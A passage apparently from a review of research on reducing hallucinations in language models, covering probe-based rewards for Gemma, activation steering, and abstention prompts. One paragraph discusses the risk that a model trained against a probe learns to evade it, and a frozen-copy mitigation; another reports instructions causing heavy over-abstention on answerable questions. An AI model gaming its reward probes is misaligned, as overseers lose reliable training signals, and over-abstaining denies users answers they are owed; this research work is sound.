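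The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check claims in Gemma's long answers, then trained probes to reproduce its judgements. One probe finds the claims and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must decide whether to keep, retract or correct it, and write a suitable reply. Separate probes for retractions and corrections estimate whether the reply solved the problem. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

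With the full system, Gemma produced 58% fewer hallucinations than before:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 came from placing the corrections and retractions in the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 came from correcting or retracting the false claims themselves.

The system got these results by generating 32 possible replies to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose the best. When the trained model runs by itself, only the 10-point gain remains. Much of the rest doesn't depend on the training, because the untrained Gemma produced about 31% fewer hallucinations when it used the same probes and corrected its answers as it wrote.

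The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so its gain didn't come from saying less. With corrections placed in the answer, the average fell to 59.1. Most scores on standard tests changed by a point or less, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

The probes caught 56 of every 100 hallucinations and missed the other 44. Of the 56 caught, Gemma corrected about 12, retracted 20 and handled 24 badly. The probes also flagged about 10 true claims for every 56 false ones they caught. Gemma can keep a flagged claim that it classifies as true, so not all of these true claims would be lost. The same Gemini pipeline supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, which could make the results look better than they would under a different grader.

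Training against a probe also risks teaching the model to score well on the probe without becoming more accurate. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text, so the trained model could influence its reward only through what it wrote, not by changing its internal states. They found no sign that it had learned to evade the probes, but say this could change with more training. The method cost about $3,800 in computing for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for checking the same replies with Gemini and web search.

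Some directions that can be read from a model's activations make poor rewards. The forum post *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* describes a maths experiment in which using a raw direction as a reward left the model worse than rewarding only correct results. The training amplified other properties mixed into the direction, such as length and style. SAE features worked better. The experiment was not about abstention, but a direction for familiarity or confidence could also have other properties mixed into it.

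Other researchers reward abstention without reading internal states. *KARL* (2026) uses the replies a model samples during training to estimate whether it knows an answer, so the estimate changes as the model does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for "I don't know" controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention r, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above r. Raising r raises this threshold but doesn't in itself improve the model's estimate of that chance.

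### Comparisons with a plain instruction

Steering and probes require access to a model's internals, but any user can tell a model to abstain when it is unsure. Of the methods above, Dr. No offers the most direct comparison with such an instruction, and the results vary with the kind of question. The table shows three tests from MM-UPD, which pairs each answerable question about an image with an unanswerable version. A pair counts as correct only if the model answers the first and abstains on the second.

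| Why the second version is unanswerable | No intervention | Instruction | Dr. No | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 30.2% | 39.5% |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 55.5% |
| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 52.5% |

Hasanov and colleagues write that steering improves on the instruction in all three tests, but in their own figures the instruction scores higher in two. Combining the two methods beat the instruction alone in every test, though by only 0.2 points in the last. When the right option was missing, rejecting answers to which the model gave a low probability did best, scoring 41.3%.

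On UNK-VQA, the instruction made the model abstain on 93.8% of unanswerable questions but answer only 6.1% of answerable ones correctly. Steering balanced the two much better. On maths, steering also produced more justified abstentions and slightly more correct answers than the instruction. The comparison is somewhat biased towards steering, because the researchers tuned its layer and strength for each benchmark but tested only one abstention instruction. A different wording might have caused less over-abstention.

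Ardoin and colleagues say that steering would have to rival prompting, but they did not test prompting. Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with other training methods and with ordinary steering. Prasad and colleagues compared their probes with asking Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. Among 256 possible corrections, those chosen using the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen using Gemma's ratings, which suggests that Gemma's internal states contained information missing from its ratings.

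Other work suggests that prompts often move the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that prompts changed how readily models refused requests more than how well those refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions. Models often chose it, even on questions they answered correctly without it. An instruction that offers an easy way to abstain can therefore make a model abstain when it knows the answer.

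An internal signal can also make an instruction more selective. When Wagner told Llama 3.1 8B to object to false premises, d′ was only 0.47, calculated here from objections instead of abstentions. Giving the instruction only on questions selected by a probe raised d′ to 0.88, although the model objected to fewer false premises. This method requires access to the model's internal state but doesn't change it, so it avoids the side effects of steering.
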